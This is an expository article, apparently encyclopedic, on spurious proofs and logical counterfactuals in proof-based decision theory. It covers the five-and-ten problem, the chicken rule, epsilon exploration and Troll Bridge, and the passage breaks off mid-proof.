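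The argument also covers only premises about the agent's own action. Slepnev warned that an agent A reasoning this way about another agent B would "fail miserably". If A disproves "B() = 1", it can prove anything about what would follow if B took action 1, and nothing A then does will make B take that action.

A proposal in the comments failed for a similar reason. It was meant for universes too complicated for the agent to prove any utility outright. The agent would look for theorems of the form "if X and A() = a, then U() = u", where X is any unproved assumption, and give more weight to utilities that depend on shorter assumptions. Slepnev pointed out that X could be "false", which is very short and, by explosion, implies every utility for every action, so the weighted sum becomes meaningless. Another commenter suggested relevance or paraconsistent logic. Someone else proposed restricting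 X to statements about the possible outputs of a particular function in the universe program, which would exclude "false".

### Agents that assume they choose well

An agent's theory can become inconsistent if it includes the premise that the agent always takes the best action. Yudkowsky (2009) discusses an early example from Gary Drescher in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*. An agent chooses among numbered actions, each worth its own number. The agent first works out that action 7 is worth 7. It then considers action 6 and reasons that, since it maximises utility, it would choose action 6 only if that action were worth at least 7, which contradicts the fact that action 6 is worth 6.

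Yudkowsky avoids this inference by cutting the hypothetical choice off from its causes. The calculation for action 6 includes what would follow from that choice, but no inferences about why the agent would have made it.

*5 and 10*, an entry on the wiki of the discussion forum LessWrong, gives a similar example in which an agent has to choose between 5 dollars and 10. The agent supposes that it takes the 5, recalls that it always takes the larger sum, and infers that 5 dollars is more than 10.

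A reader of Slepnev's post proposed axioms that lead to a contradiction. The axioms gave the payoffs of the two actions and a rule for maximising: if A() = a implies U() = u, A() = b implies U() = v, and u is greater than v, then A() ≠ b. With the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, the rule gives A() ≠ 2, as intended. But A() ≠ 2 also yields the vacuous conditional "if A() = 2, then U() = 1,000,000,000". Since 1,000,000,000 is greater than the 1,000,000 for action 1, the rule also gives A() ≠ 1. The agent has to take one of the two actions, so the axioms are inconsistent.

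The commenter who found this contradiction concluded that the theory in which the agent looks for arguments should not include the rule for turning arguments into actions. In fact, no agent could satisfy the proposed rule, because every conditional about an action the agent rejects is true, including those in which the action yields an enormous utility. Slepnev's agent can satisfy its own, weaker rule because it compares only the utilities for which it has found proofs.

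The wiki entry also describes an agent that takes the 5 dollars because it overrates them. The agent proves that it will never take the 5, so "A() = 5" is false and implies any utility, which makes taking the 5 look best. By Slepnev's argument, this cannot happen with a consistent theory. If the agent took the 5, PA could prove that it had, which would contradict the proof that it never would. The danger is instead that the agent underrates the 10 dollars. The entry cautions that whether an agent is vulnerable depends on what it can deduce about itself.

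### The five-and-ten problem

Benson-Tilsen gives a derivation in which this happens. The agent is the one described earlier, which uses a proof oracle and records the first provable utility on each action's list. It gets utility 5 if it takes action 5 and utility 10 if it takes action 10.

Suppose the list for action 5 begins with 5 and the list for action 10 begins with 0. Every line in the table below is a theorem of PA.

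| Line | Sentence | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A() = 5 → U() = 5 | the universe program |
| 2 | □(A() = 5 → U() = 5) | from line 1, by necessitation |
| 3* | The agent records 5 for action 5. | from line 2 and the search order |
| 4 | □(A() = 5) → □(A() ≠ 10) | the agent returns only one value |
| 5 | □(A() = 5) → □(A() = 10 → U() = 0) | from line 4, by the vacuous conditional |
| 6* | □(A() = 5) → the agent records 0 for action 10 | from line 5 and the search order |
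| 7 | □(A() = 5) → A() = 5 | from lines 3 and 6, since 5 is more than 0 |
| 8 | A() = 5 | from line 7, by Löb's theorem |

PA therefore proves that the agent takes action 5, and if PA is sound, the agent does take it. The oracle confirms that "if A() = 10, then U() = 0" is provable, so the agent records 0 for action 10 and never asks about any other utility.

The asterisks mark the two steps that depend on the search order. Line 2 shows only that a proof exists, while line 3 requires PA to prove that the agent will use that proof. Line 6 requires PA to prove that the agent checks utility 0 before any other utility for action 10. Benson-Tilsen points out that these steps cannot always be available, because the same reasoning with the actions exchanged would then prove A() = 10, and PA would be inconsistent.

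The order of the lists can decide the outcome. If the list for action 10 begins with 10 and the list for action 5 begins with 0, the derivation works with the actions exchanged. PA then proves that the agent takes action 10, and it gets the larger sum. The agent has also recorded the false-looking claim that action 5 leads to 0, but the claim does no harm in this case.

When the agent takes action 5, nothing is wrong with its theory. PA remains consistent, and these three theorems are all true:

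- If A() = 5, then U() = 5.
- If A() = 10, then U() = 0.
- If A() = 10, then U() = 10.

The last two statements do not conflict, because A() = 10 is false. The proof that action 10 leads to 0 is a *spurious proof*, a valid proof that leads the agent to reject an action by establishing a vacuous conditional about it. The agent rejects action 10 because of the conditional, which is true because the agent rejects the action. Two FairBots cooperate through the same kind of circular reasoning, but there Löb's theorem produces the intended outcome.

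An agent that compared all the theorems it found, as Slepnev's did in 2010, would block the derivation at line 7, because it would also find the easy proof that action 10 leads to 10 and keep the higher number. An agent with an oracle and unlimited candidate utilities can't do this, because a refuted action has no highest provable utility. Nesov's remedy was the chicken rule, which makes an agent take any action it can prove it will not take. Benson-Tilsen later proved which search orders are safe without such a rule.

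Fallenstein attributes the problem to comparing actions. An agent that accepts any action it can prove to be worth at least 7 makes no comparison, and it cannot choose the 5 if its theory is consistent. Realistic agents can rarely prove that an action is the best one, but the problem can still occur if they have a built-in fallback. If the fallback is to take the 10, the agent may prove that taking the 10 leads to a utility of 1 and switch to the 5.

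### A proof from a malicious source

Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (updateless decision theory), credits Fallenstein with first noticing that spurious proofs were a problem for agents of this kind. Nesov and another contributor had asked for a precise example. In Slepnev's example, an agent receives a proof from outside, checks it, and follows its recommendation if it is valid. Otherwise the agent solves the problem on its own.

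In his first version, the agent was a program A(P) that took a proof P as its input, and P had to be a proof about A(P). This doesn't work because P would have to contain a statement that includes the whole of P. Slepnev therefore introduced a program Q that produces the proof. A statement can refer to Q's output by using Q's code, which is much shorter than the proof. The programs are then:

```
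U():
    if A(Q()) = 1: return 5
    otherwise: return 10

A(P):
    if P is a valid proof, for some a and u, that
        "if A(Q()) = a, then U() = u,
         and if A(Q()) is not a, then U() is at most u":
        return a
    otherwise: choose in some other way
```

The agent follows a recommendation only if it comes with a proof that no other action does better. A helpful proof finder could supply such a proof for action 2, because U() is 10 if the agent returns 2 and at most 10 if it returns anything else.

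The malicious Q goes through all possible proofs and returns the first one it finds of a different sentence, X: "if A(Q()) = 1, then U() = 5, and if A(Q()) ≠ 1, then U() is at most 5." X and Q refer to each other, which the programmer can arrange by quining. PA proves X, even though X looks false at first because U() returns 10 if the agent does not return 1.

| Line | Sentence | Justification |
|---|---|---|
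| 1 | □X → Q() is a valid proof of X | Q searches until it finds one |
| 2 | □X → A(Q()) = 1 | the agent follows a valid proof |
| 3 | □X → U() = 5 | from line 2 and the universe program |
| 4 | □X → X | from lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | X | from line 4, by Löb's theorem |

At line 4, the first half of X holds because the agent returns 1 and gets 5. The second half holds because its premise, that the agent does not return 1, is false. X is therefore a theorem, Q finds a proof of it, and the agent returns 1 and gets 5 instead of 10.

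Checking the proof does not protect the agent, because the proof is valid. PA proves, without any inconsistency, both that action 1 is best and that action 2 is best in the sense the agent's test requires. Whoever supplies the proof therefore decides which action the agent takes. The same construction works for any other action, so Slepnev concluded that an agent cannot safely rely on a proof finder just because all its proofs are valid.

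He was more troubled that a proof finder might behave this way by accident. Suppose the universe program runs a long, complicated computation before it returns 10. An ordinary proof that action 2 is best has to establish what happens in that branch, so it becomes much longer. The spurious proof for action 1 stays about the same length, because it uses Löb's theorem to show that the program never reaches the branch and so doesn't have to examine it. A proof finder that starts with the actions likely to have the shortest proofs, which seems a sensible way to save time, may then find the spurious proof first.

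If the long branch returned 0 instead of 10, action 1 would be the best choice, but the agent might still take it because of the same spurious proof. A good choice is therefore weak evidence that an agent has evaluated its alternatives properly.

### Advice that is true and misleading

A comment under Slepnev's 2010 post had already described a similar problem for agents that use probabilities. Suppose an agent consults an adviser that assigns a probability to each conditional about the agent's actions, and the agent then maximises expected utility. The commenter had once thought an adviser could be tested by checking how much probability it assigned to false statements.

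The counterexample is a universe where action 1 yields a utility of 1,000 and action 2 yields 5. A malicious adviser assigns 99 per cent to "if A() = 1, then U() = 1" and 99 per cent to "if A() = 2, then U() = 5". As long as the adviser doesn't put much of the remaining probability for action 1 on high utilities, the agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Both conditionals are then true, the first because the agent didn't take action 1. The adviser therefore passes the test, although the agent got 995 less than it would have from action 1.

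This matters for Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, which left inferring consequences to an unspecified "mathematical intuition module". One reply to the comment said that such a module could be completely truthful and still be evil, and attributed this to the difference between true and provable statements. The malicious proof finder of 2012 weakens that explanation, because it supplies only provable statements and misleads the agent just as effectively.

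### From spurious proofs to spurious counterfactuals

Demski and Garrabrant present a version of the five-and-ten problem in which the agent finds the harmful proof without help. Their universe program returns whatever number the agent returns.

```
A():
    search for a long time for a proof, with x and y
        each equal to 0, 5 or 10, that
        "if A() = 5, then U() = x, and if A() = 10, then U() = y"
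    if a proof turns up with x > y: return 5
    otherwise: return 10
```

With a long enough search, the agent takes the 5, although one would expect it to find no such proof and take the 10. Let P be the sentence "if A() = 5, then U() = 5, and if A() = 10, then U() = 0". If P is provable and the search is long enough, the agent will find a proof with x greater than y and return 5. P is then true, since its first half describes what happens and its second half has a false premise. This reasoning can be formalized in the theory, so by Löb's theorem the theory proves P, and the agent returns 5. Searching for longer doesn't correct the mistake, because the agent needs a long search to find the proof.

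Demski and Garrabrant admit that the set-up favours this result. The agent returns 5 if it finds a suitable proof and 10 by default, so the order of the search hardly matters. If it instead tried short proofs first and took whichever action the first proof about both actions favoured, it would take the 10, because the ordinary proof is very short. But this also depends on the universe program being simple. With an equivalent program that is harder to predict, the spurious proof may again be the shorter one.

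Some researchers use the term *spurious counterfactual* for the same problem in agents that do not rely on proofs. A counterfactual is a claim about what would happen if the agent took an action that it does not take. If a counterfactual wrongly implies that an action is bad, the agent avoids the action and may never get the feedback that would correct the mistake.

Agents that use conditional probabilities have a related problem. The probability of an outcome B given an action A is P(B and A) / P(A). In standard Bayesian theory, an agent assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, so if it knows its own source code, it is certain which action it will take and gives every other action probability 0. For those other actions, the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined.

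A common reply is that a real agent is never certain of its own behaviour, since its hardware may fail. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that this helps much. An agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces a five-and-ten problem can still go wrong within that 95 per cent. A small probability of taking the other action makes the formula defined, but does not make its answers sensible. They describe an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It goes left because it expects that going right would mean it had gone insane, with many other bad consequences. If this is its only reason, it has not evaluated the right-hand path.

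Another approach is to make the agent try each action occasionally to learn what it leads to. This works only if the agent cannot predict when it is about to experiment. Otherwise it may treat the experiment as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. Even unpredictable experiments can mislead it. Suppose the agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A single random theft might go unpunished because the interviewer could not have predicted it, but a policy of stealing would cost the agent the job.

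Demski and Garrabrant note that people rarely have this problem. Someone who knows they will take the 10 dollars may predict something absurd about taking the 5, such as that they would have to be blind, but they still take the 10. A formal agent can make equally absurd predictions about taking the 10, and it then takes the 5.

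## Rules against proving one's own action, 2011 to 2023

In the five-and-ten problem, the agent rejects the 10 dollars because its theory proves "if A() = 10, then U() = 0", which the theory can prove only if it also refutes "A() = 10". If the theory could not refute any of the available actions, the agent would find no vacuous conditionals. A programmer can prevent these refutations by changing the agent's program, since what the theory can prove about the agent depends on that program.

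Vladimir Nesov worked out how to do this in April 2011, during discussions on a mailing list about decision theory. His instruction was: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity." Slepnev published the idea that December in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, where the agent has a proof oracle and follows three steps:

1. If the theory proves "A() ≠ a" for some action a, return a at once.
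2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a utility u such that the theory proves "if A() = a, then U() = u". If there is none for some action, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest utility found in step 2.

Step 1 is the chicken rule. If the theory proves that the agent won't take an action, the agent takes it, so any such proof would make the theory unsound. Slepnev called this "playing chicken with the universe", after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

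### Why the agent finds one utility for each action

Suppose the theory is PA, PA is sound, and the universe program returns 5 if A() = 5 and 10 if A() = 10. The proof that the agent chooses correctly is short:

1. From the universe program alone, PA proves "if A() = 5, then U() = 5" and "if A() = 10, then U() = 10". The agent can therefore find a utility for each action.
2. Suppose PA also proved a different utility for one of the actions, for example "if A() = 10, then U() = 0". Then A() = 10 would imply 10 = 0, so PA would prove "A() ≠ 10".
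3. The chicken rule would make the agent return 10, unless PA also refuted "A() = 5" and the agent checked that first, in which case it would return 5. Either way, PA would have proved that the agent does not take the action it takes.
4. A sound theory proves nothing false, so PA proves exactly one utility for each action. The agent finds 5 and 10, and returns 10.

The search order no longer matters, because there are no other utilities to find. Slepnev made this argument about Newcomb's problem and noted that it also applies to a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs.

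"If A() = 5, then U() = 1,000" is still true, because the agent does not take action 5, but PA can no longer prove it. PA also cannot prove that the agent takes action 10. If it could, it would also prove "A() ≠ 5", and the agent would take action 5.

One reader thought this made the argument self-defeating, because the argument shows that A() = 10, so any theory that could express it would also prove A() ≠ 5 and would be unsound. Other readers answered that the agent uses PA, while the argument needs a stronger theory because it assumes that PA is sound, which PA cannot prove but standard set theory can. If the agent used set theory instead, proving what it chooses would require an even stronger theory.

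Nesov also pointed out that, since PA does not refute "A() = 5", adding that sentence to PA as an axiom produces a consistent theory. The same is true of every other action, so the agent has a consistent account of what would follow from each action, including those it rejects. At first Nesov thought this might solve a long-standing problem about counterfactuals, but he soon became less enthusiastic. One could get much the same result by replacing the agent, wherever it occurs in the universe program, with an equivalent program that PA cannot analyse, but the hard part is finding all those places.

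The rule does not help when step 2 finds no utility for some action. A reader suggested assigning such actions a utility of 0. Slepnev agreed that this would work as a program but was reluctant to call its choices optimal. Utilities are often missing in this way in games between different programs, and he had no good solution for those games.

### When the theory is not sound

The proof has to assume that PA is sound, not just consistent. Suppose the agent uses theory T and checks action 10 before action 5. If T refuted "A() = 10", it could prove by necessitation that this refutation exists, and then prove from the agent's program that the agent returns 10. T would then be inconsistent, so a consistent theory never refutes the first action on the agent's list.

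The same reasoning fails for action 5. The agent reaches that check only if T does not refute "A() = 10", and T cannot prove that it fails to refute something unless it proves its own consistency. For example, the theory PA* described earlier is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. It therefore proves that every sentence is provable in PA*, including "A() ≠ 10". From this it proves that the chicken rule will make the agent return 10, and so that "A() ≠ 5". But the oracle correctly reports that PA* does not prove "A() ≠ 10", so the agent moves on to action 5, finds that PA* proves "A() ≠ 5", and takes the 5.

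| The agent's theory | Actions it refutes | What the agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| sound | none | the best action |
| consistent, but proves its own inconsistency | all except the first on the list | the second action on the list |
| inconsistent | all | the first action on the list |

If the theory is inconsistent, the agent stops at its first check and takes the first action on its list, whatever the outcome. It gets the larger sum only if 10 happens to be listed first.

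For two actions, it is enough that the theory does not prove its own inconsistency, □⊥. With a third action, the theory must also not prove □□⊥, and each further action adds a condition with one more box. A sound theory meets all these conditions.

The order of the checks can matter even when PA is sound. Suppose two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and their programs are identical except that one checks "cooperate" first and the other checks "defect" first. If PA were inconsistent, the first would cooperate and the second would defect. PA cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that the two agents act alike, and identical agents rely on such a proof to cooperate.

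### Predicting the action from the search order

Benson-Tilsen asked in 2014 what happens without the rule. His agent goes through a list of utilities for each action and records the first one that PA can prove. He assumes that PA is sound and can prove the true utility of each action, as in the five-and-ten problem. His theorem then predicts the agent's choice from each action's true utility and the first utility on that action's list.

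The rest of the list makes no difference. If PA proves that the agent will not take an action, every utility is provable for that action, so the agent records the first on the list. Otherwise, only the true utility is provable, so the agent records that one.

In the earlier example with actions 5 and 10, action 5 *dominates* action 10 if its true utility and the first utility on its list are both higher than the first utility on the list for action 10. The agent takes action 5 if it dominates action 10, and otherwise takes action 10. The proofs of both cases use Löb's theorem.

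If action 5 dominates action 10, the argument is much like the earlier derivation of the spurious proof. A refutation of "A() = 10" would make the agent record the first utility on the list for action 10, which is lower than anything it could record for action 5. PA therefore proves □(A() ≠ 10) → A() ≠ 10, so by Löb's theorem it also proves A() ≠ 10.

Suppose action 5 does not dominate action 10, but the agent takes action 5. PA is sound, so it has not refuted "A() = 5", and the agent recorded the action's true utility, 5. It must have recorded less than 5 for action 10, since ties go to the higher-numbered action. That number is not the true utility of action 10, so it is the first on action 10's list, and PA has refuted "A() = 10". Because action 5 does not dominate action 10, the first number on action 5's list must be no higher than the first on action 10's. PA can then prove that if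 "A() ≠ 5" is provable, the agent records too low a number for action 5 to take it. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A() ≠ 5, which contradicts its soundness. So the agent takes action 10.

The following table gives some examples, assuming that 100 is the highest possible utility.

| First utility tried for action 5 | First utility tried for action 10 | Does action 5 dominate? | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|
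| 5 | 0 | yes | 5 |
| 100 | 3 | yes | 5 |
| 0 | 3 | no, because 0 is less than 3 | 10 |
| 100 | 100 | no, because 5 is less than 100 | 10 |

In the first row, a spurious proof misleads the agent. In the second, the list for action 5 starts with the highest possible utility, but this does not help because the list for action 10 starts too low.

When the agent has more than two actions, an action is *safe* if it dominates every better action and no worse action dominates it. Benson-Tilsen proved that there is always exactly one safe action and that the agent takes it.

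A programmer usually does not know the payoffs in advance and wants lists that work in every universe. According to a corollary of the theorem, the only way to guarantee the best action is to begin every list with the highest possible utility. If there is no highest utility, the lists can begin with the symbol ∞, which counts as greater than any number. To see why, suppose the lowest first entry belongs to action i and is less than the highest possible utility. In some universe, another action pays slightly more than that entry, and action i pays far more. The other action then dominates action i, so the agent never takes action i, however much it pays. (There is a small exception if the possible utilities form a finite list. The highest-numbered action can start one step below the top, because it wins ties.)

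This search order amounts to the chicken rule. No action has a utility of ∞, so PA can prove "if A() = a, then U() = ∞" only by refuting "A() = a". The first query about each action therefore checks whether PA proves that the agent won't take it, as the chicken rule does. If the oracle ever answered yes, the agent would record ∞ and take an action that PA had proved it wouldn't take, which cannot happen if PA is sound.

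The result also holds for agents that don't use lists. Consider any agent with two actions that always reaches a decision, however it uses the oracle's answers. If the oracle confirmed every conditional about both actions, the agent would take one of them, here called action 1. Now suppose the oracle confirms every conditional about action 2 but only the correct one about action 1. If the agent would still take action 1, PA can prove that if PA refutes action 2, the agent takes action 1. By Löb's theorem, PA then refutes action 2, and the agent takes action 1 even where action 2 pays a fortune. To do well in every simple universe, the agent must instead take action 2 when PA refutes only that action, as the chicken rule requires.

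### Searching from the best outcome down

Slepnev later described an agent that needs no separate chicken rule. *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (2014) represents the agent and the universe by formulas of provability logic, in which □ stands for provability in PA. There are finitely many outcomes, ranked from best to worst. Starting with the best outcome, the agent looks for an action such that PA proves that taking it implies that outcome. It takes the action if there is one, and otherwise moves to the next outcome.

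If PA proved that the agent does not take some action, it would also prove that the action leads to the best outcome, and the agent would choose it. A commenter on the post pointed out that this search therefore already contains a kind of chicken rule. Slepnev said he no longer remembered why the explicit rule had been necessary. Someone replied that the 2011 agent looked for only one utility for each action, so a low one could mislead it.

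Some spurious proofs remain, but they do no harm. Suppose the best outcome is 10 and the agent considers action 10 first. PA proves that action 10 leads to this outcome and that the agent will therefore take it. PA can then prove that the agent won't take action 5, which makes it trivially provable that action 5 would also lead to 10. By then the agent has already found a way to get 10. The agent either obtains the best outcome or finds no spurious proofs.

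*From halting oracles to modal logic* shows how to work out such an agent's choice without an oracle. Its example has two actions and two outcomes:

```
A():
    if PA proves "if A() = 1, then U() = 10": return 1
    if PA proves "if A() = 2, then U() = 10": return 2
    return 2
```

The universe pays 10 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. Let P be the sentence "A() = 1". Then "U() = 10" is equivalent to P, and the agent returns 1 exactly when PA proves the first conditional, so PA proves

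P ↔ □(P → P).

P → P is a logical truth, so PA proves □(P → P), and therefore P. The agent takes action 1 and gets 10.

If we swap the payoffs, "U() = 10" is equivalent to ¬P, and PA proves P ↔ □(P → ¬P). Since P → ¬P is equivalent to ¬P, this simplifies to

P ↔ □¬P.

The agent takes action 1 if and only if PA proves that it doesn't. This is the chicken rule for action 1, although the programmer did not write it into the program. PA can also prove that if there is a PA proof that the agent doesn't take action 1, then PA is inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, there is no such proof, and the agent takes action 2 and gets 10.

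The approach requires a finite set of outcomes. If utilities can be arbitrarily high, the agent has no best outcome from which to begin.

### Objections to the rule

Benson-Tilsen proved that his agents need the rule, but he did not find it satisfactory, because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. An agent deciding whether to buy a train ticket would like to know whether it will make the journey, and the rule prevents its theory from proving this either way. He took his theorem as some evidence that this loss of self-knowledge may be unavoidable for an agent that knows every consequence of its axioms, and as a reason to study agents that do not.

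He also left open whether an agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own program. Step 1 affects what the theory can prove, so removing it may bring the spurious proofs back. But it might seem safe to delete, because it never returns anything if the theory is sound.

The rule also gives the agent an odd view of the actions it rejects. In the five-and-ten problem, it is a theorem of PA that the agent takes action 5 only if PA proves that the agent does not take it. Theorems of this kind mislead such agents in the later Troll Bridge problem.

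*Two issues with playing chicken with the universe* objects that a theory may reach a contradiction through something correlated with the action. Suppose an agent always pictures a number just before choosing it, and brain scans show that it will picture 5. One might prove that it will picture 5 without first proving that it will choose 5. One could also prove that if it chooses 10, it will picture 10 and not 5. Assuming that it chooses 10 then produces a contradiction, from which one can prove that choosing 10 yields any utility. A perfect predictor of the choice could cause the same problem.

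This objection does not defeat an agent with a proof oracle. If choosing 10 leads to any contradiction, the theory proves "A() ≠ 10" and the agent takes the 10. A sound theory therefore cannot contain both the scan results and the link between picture and choice. The objection is stronger against an agent with a limited search, which may find the misleading conditional before the refutation. The post also calls the rule a hack because it excludes one kind of contradiction without defining what a counterfactual is. That criticism seems fair, and Nesov's second thoughts about his consistent theories support it.

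### Conditioning on probability zero

The chicken rule does not carry over easily to agents that use probabilities. In Wei Dai's original version of updateless decision theory, the agent evaluates a policy by conditioning on the sentence that it follows that policy. If the agent is certain that it will not take action a, the conditional probabilities for that action are 0/0. Any number x fits, because x × 0 = 0, so the agent's beliefs are compatible with any probability for any utility. Similarly, a theory that refutes "A() = a" proves, for every utility, that action a leads to it. The two problems tend to arise together, because a coherent assignment of probabilities gives 0 to every sentence the theory refutes.

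The most direct counterpart of the chicken rule is to take any action that has probability 0. If the agent's beliefs about itself are accurate, no action will then have probability 0. To apply the rule, the agent needs probabilities for statements about its own probabilities. Paul Christiano and others had proposed a coherent way to assign these in 2013. Benson-Tilsen warned that in this framework the rule might guarantee an action only an infinitesimal probability, above 0 but smaller than any ordinary fraction.

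Another option is to have the agent take any action whose probability it puts below a threshold, such as one in a million. If the agent's beliefs about itself are accurate, every action then has at least that probability, so the conditional probabilities are defined. But if the agent makes many decisions and its probabilities match its behaviour, it must take each bad action about once in a million decisions.

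### Exploring at random

An agent can also occasionally act at random. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) describes this as the counterpart of the chicken rule for agents that use logical inductors. A logical inductor simulates a market in which traders bet on sentences, and it uses the prices as the sentences' probabilities.

Such an agent can fail the five-and-ten problem much as a proof-based agent does. Suppose one trader has most of the money and uses it to bet that taking the 10 leads to low utility. The bet is conditional, so the market cancels it if the agent does not take the 10. The agent believes the prices and takes the 5. The trader loses nothing and can place the same bet in the next round.

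Under epsilon exploration, the agent takes each action at random with a small probability ε. When it happens to take the 10, the trader loses money and the prices improve. In the long run, the agent takes the 10 in all but a fraction of about ε of its decisions.

A reader suggested leaving the agent's actions alone and adding traders whose bets would keep the probability of each action above ε. Another replied that this would not work, because the misleading trader loses money only if the agent actually takes the 10, not if the agent merely believes it might.

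Exploration has its own problems. A single random action could be disastrous, and an agent that makes many decisions will eventually take it. According to the post, a more serious problem is that a random action may not have the same consequences as a deliberate one, as in the earlier example of the security guard.

Suppose the agent gets a reward for taking the 10 but a much larger one if a predictor expects it to take the 5. The predictor knows only as much as the agent, so it cannot tell when the agent will explore. Its prediction in those rounds is the same whichever action the agent takes, so taking the 10 always adds to the agent's reward. The agent learns to take the 10 nearly every time, the predictor comes to expect this, and the agent misses the larger reward. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that tries to imitate it, the agent learns to defect for the same reason.

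Readers of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* had run into this difficulty in 2011. One suggested assuming in the proofs that each copy of the agent has a small chance of being a program that acts at random. In Newcomb's problem, one copy determines the prediction and another makes the choice. If the copies randomise independently and the agent normally takes both boxes, a copy that takes one box at random will almost always find it empty, so one-boxing looks worthless. Slepnev replied that the copies would have to randomise together, which is not very realistic in problems like the Prisoner's Dilemma.

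### A version without an oracle

In February 2023 a contributor to LessWrong proposed nearly the same rule without knowing about Nesov's. The contributor's agent is an ordinary program with no oracle. For each action s, it goes through the proofs of PA in order of length and does one of two things:

- If it finds a proof that it will not take s, it returns s at once.
- If it finds a proof that s leads to some utility, it records that utility, finishes checking proofs of the same length, and moves on to the next action.

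If the agent finds no refutation, it takes the action with the highest recorded utility. In effect, it threatens to do something impossible. The author compared the idea to a device the logician J. Barkley Rosser used in 1936 to strengthen Gödel's first incompleteness theorem.

Suppose the shortest proof that assigns a utility to s has length n. If PA is consistent, it has no refutation of s of length n or less. If it had one, the program would find it and return s. PA can prove the output of any ordinary program that halts, so it would also prove that the program returns s, contradicting the refutation. This argument requires only consistency, whereas the version with an oracle requires soundness.

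The recorded conditional therefore cannot come from a refutation by explosion, since such a proof would be longer than the refutation. But a misleading conditional might have a short proof that does not use such a refutation. Suppose it has a proof of length 1,000, and the shortest ordinary proof of the action's true utility has length 5,000. Together they refute the action in a little over 6,000, but the program stops searching for refutations at 1,000. The author suggested searching further, for instance to n + 100, but that would not be far enough in this case. In 2011 Slepnev had rejected a similar test, based on whether the shortest proof of a conditional goes through a refutation of its premise. He pointed out that changing the formal system to make some proofs longer than others can defeat the test.

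The author also proposed a joke version for people, in which anyone who concludes while deliberating that they would definitely not do something must do it immediately. A footnote recommended listing acceptable options first.

Nesov replied that the idea was already known as the chicken rule, which had dealt with spurious proofs in the original proof-based agents in 2011. He added that agents formulated in provability logic do not need the rule, and that the results about them also hold without an oracle, given a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length. The author acknowledged the earlier work in a note at the top of the post, but still thought it was a bit of a cheat to give a program an oracle for questions its own theory could not decide.

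## The Troll Bridge problem, 2015 to 2022

The chicken rule keeps a sound theory from proving that the agent won't take a particular available action, so the theory proves no vacuous conditionals about those actions. An agent that follows the rule can still reject the best action, because its theory may prove that the action leads to a bad outcome without proving that the agent won't take it. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein found a decision problem in which this happens.

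### An action that pays unless PA refutes it

The agent has two actions, and there are three possible outcomes.

| Action | Condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | PA does not prove that the agent won't take action 1 | best |
| 1 | PA proves that the agent won't take action 1 | worst |
| 2 | none | middle |

If PA is sound, any agent that takes action 1, even without reasoning, gets the best outcome, because PA cannot have proved that the agent wouldn't take that action.

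Fallenstein's agent searches from the best outcome down, like Slepnev's of 2014, so it has the chicken rule in effect built in. It considers action 1 before action 2 at each outcome, but it ends up taking action 2. The following argument can be carried out in PA:

1. Suppose PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, the outcome is the worst", and suppose the agent does take action 1.
2. PA easily proves that action 2 leads to the middle outcome, so the search never gets as far as the worst one. The agent must have taken action 1 because PA proved that it leads to the best or the middle outcome.
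3. PA then proves that action 1 leads to two different outcomes, so it proves that the agent does not take action 1.
4. By the rules of the problem, the outcome is the worst.

PA can therefore prove that the conditional in step 1 is true if it is provable. Löb's theorem then implies that PA proves the conditional. If the agent now took action 1, the conditional would be true only if PA had refuted something true, which a sound theory never does. So the agent takes action 2 and gets the middle outcome.

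In 2011, Nesov hoped to evaluate each rejected action by adding to PA the sentence that the agent takes it. Fallenstein's example shows that this can fail, because the theory for action 1 is consistent but unsound. In that theory, the agent takes action 1 only because PA has proved that it won't, and this leads to the worst outcome.

In the new problem, PA proves exactly one outcome for each action, but one of the two conditionals is still misleading, and the agent has no sign of this. Fallenstein had earlier shown that, under that condition, an agent of this kind chooses the best action as judged by its own conditionals. By contrast, if a problem rewards action 1 when PA is consistent and action 2 otherwise, PA proves nothing about what either action leads to, so nobody would expect the agent to choose well.

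An agent can avoid this problem by using a stronger theory, PA+1, which assumes that PA is consistent. PA+1 can prove that PA does not refute action 1, so the agent takes action 1. But the problem returns if the rules are changed so that the outcome depends on what PA+1 proves.

### Judging conditionals by the length of their proofs

At a decision theory workshop that May, Scott Garrabrant conjectured that proof length could separate sensible conditionals from misleading ones. Under this conjecture, if the shortest proof of "if P then Q" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "if P then not-Q", then Q is what would have happened if P had been true. In the five-and-ten problem, for example, the universe program gives a very short proof that taking the 10 leads to 10, while the spurious proof that it leads to 0 has to use Löb's theorem.

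Garrabrant deliberately left the conjecture informal. Nobody had a definition of what would really have happened, so he relied on cases where people tend to agree. In Newcomb's problem, the second box would be empty if the player took both, whether or not the player does. He offered proof length only as a sufficient condition, not as a definition. Most people at the workshop suspected that the conjecture was false but couldn't find a good counterexample, and they started to call it the Trolljecture. (Slepnev's 2012 example with a slow branch already looks like trouble for it, since the spurious proof there can be the shorter one.)

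Sam Eisenstat soon found a counterexample and presented a simplified form of it in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. The programs are:

```
U():
    if A() = 1:
        return 10 if PA is consistent, otherwise 0
    otherwise: return 5

A():
    if PA proves "if A() = 1, then U() = 10": return 1
    otherwise: return 2
```

If PA is consistent, returning 1 would pay 10. But PA proves "if A() = 1, then U() = 0", by an argument that uses Gödel's second theorem:

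1. Working in PA, suppose that A() = 1 and U() ≠ 0. The universe program would have returned 0 if PA were inconsistent, so PA is consistent.
2. The agent returned 1, so PA proves "if A() = 1, then U() = 10". PA can verify that this proof exists, so it also proves that the agent returns 1, and therefore that U() = 10.
3. Since PA is consistent, it does not also prove "if A() = 1, then U() = 0". This means that adding the supposition of step 1 to PA gives a consistent theory.
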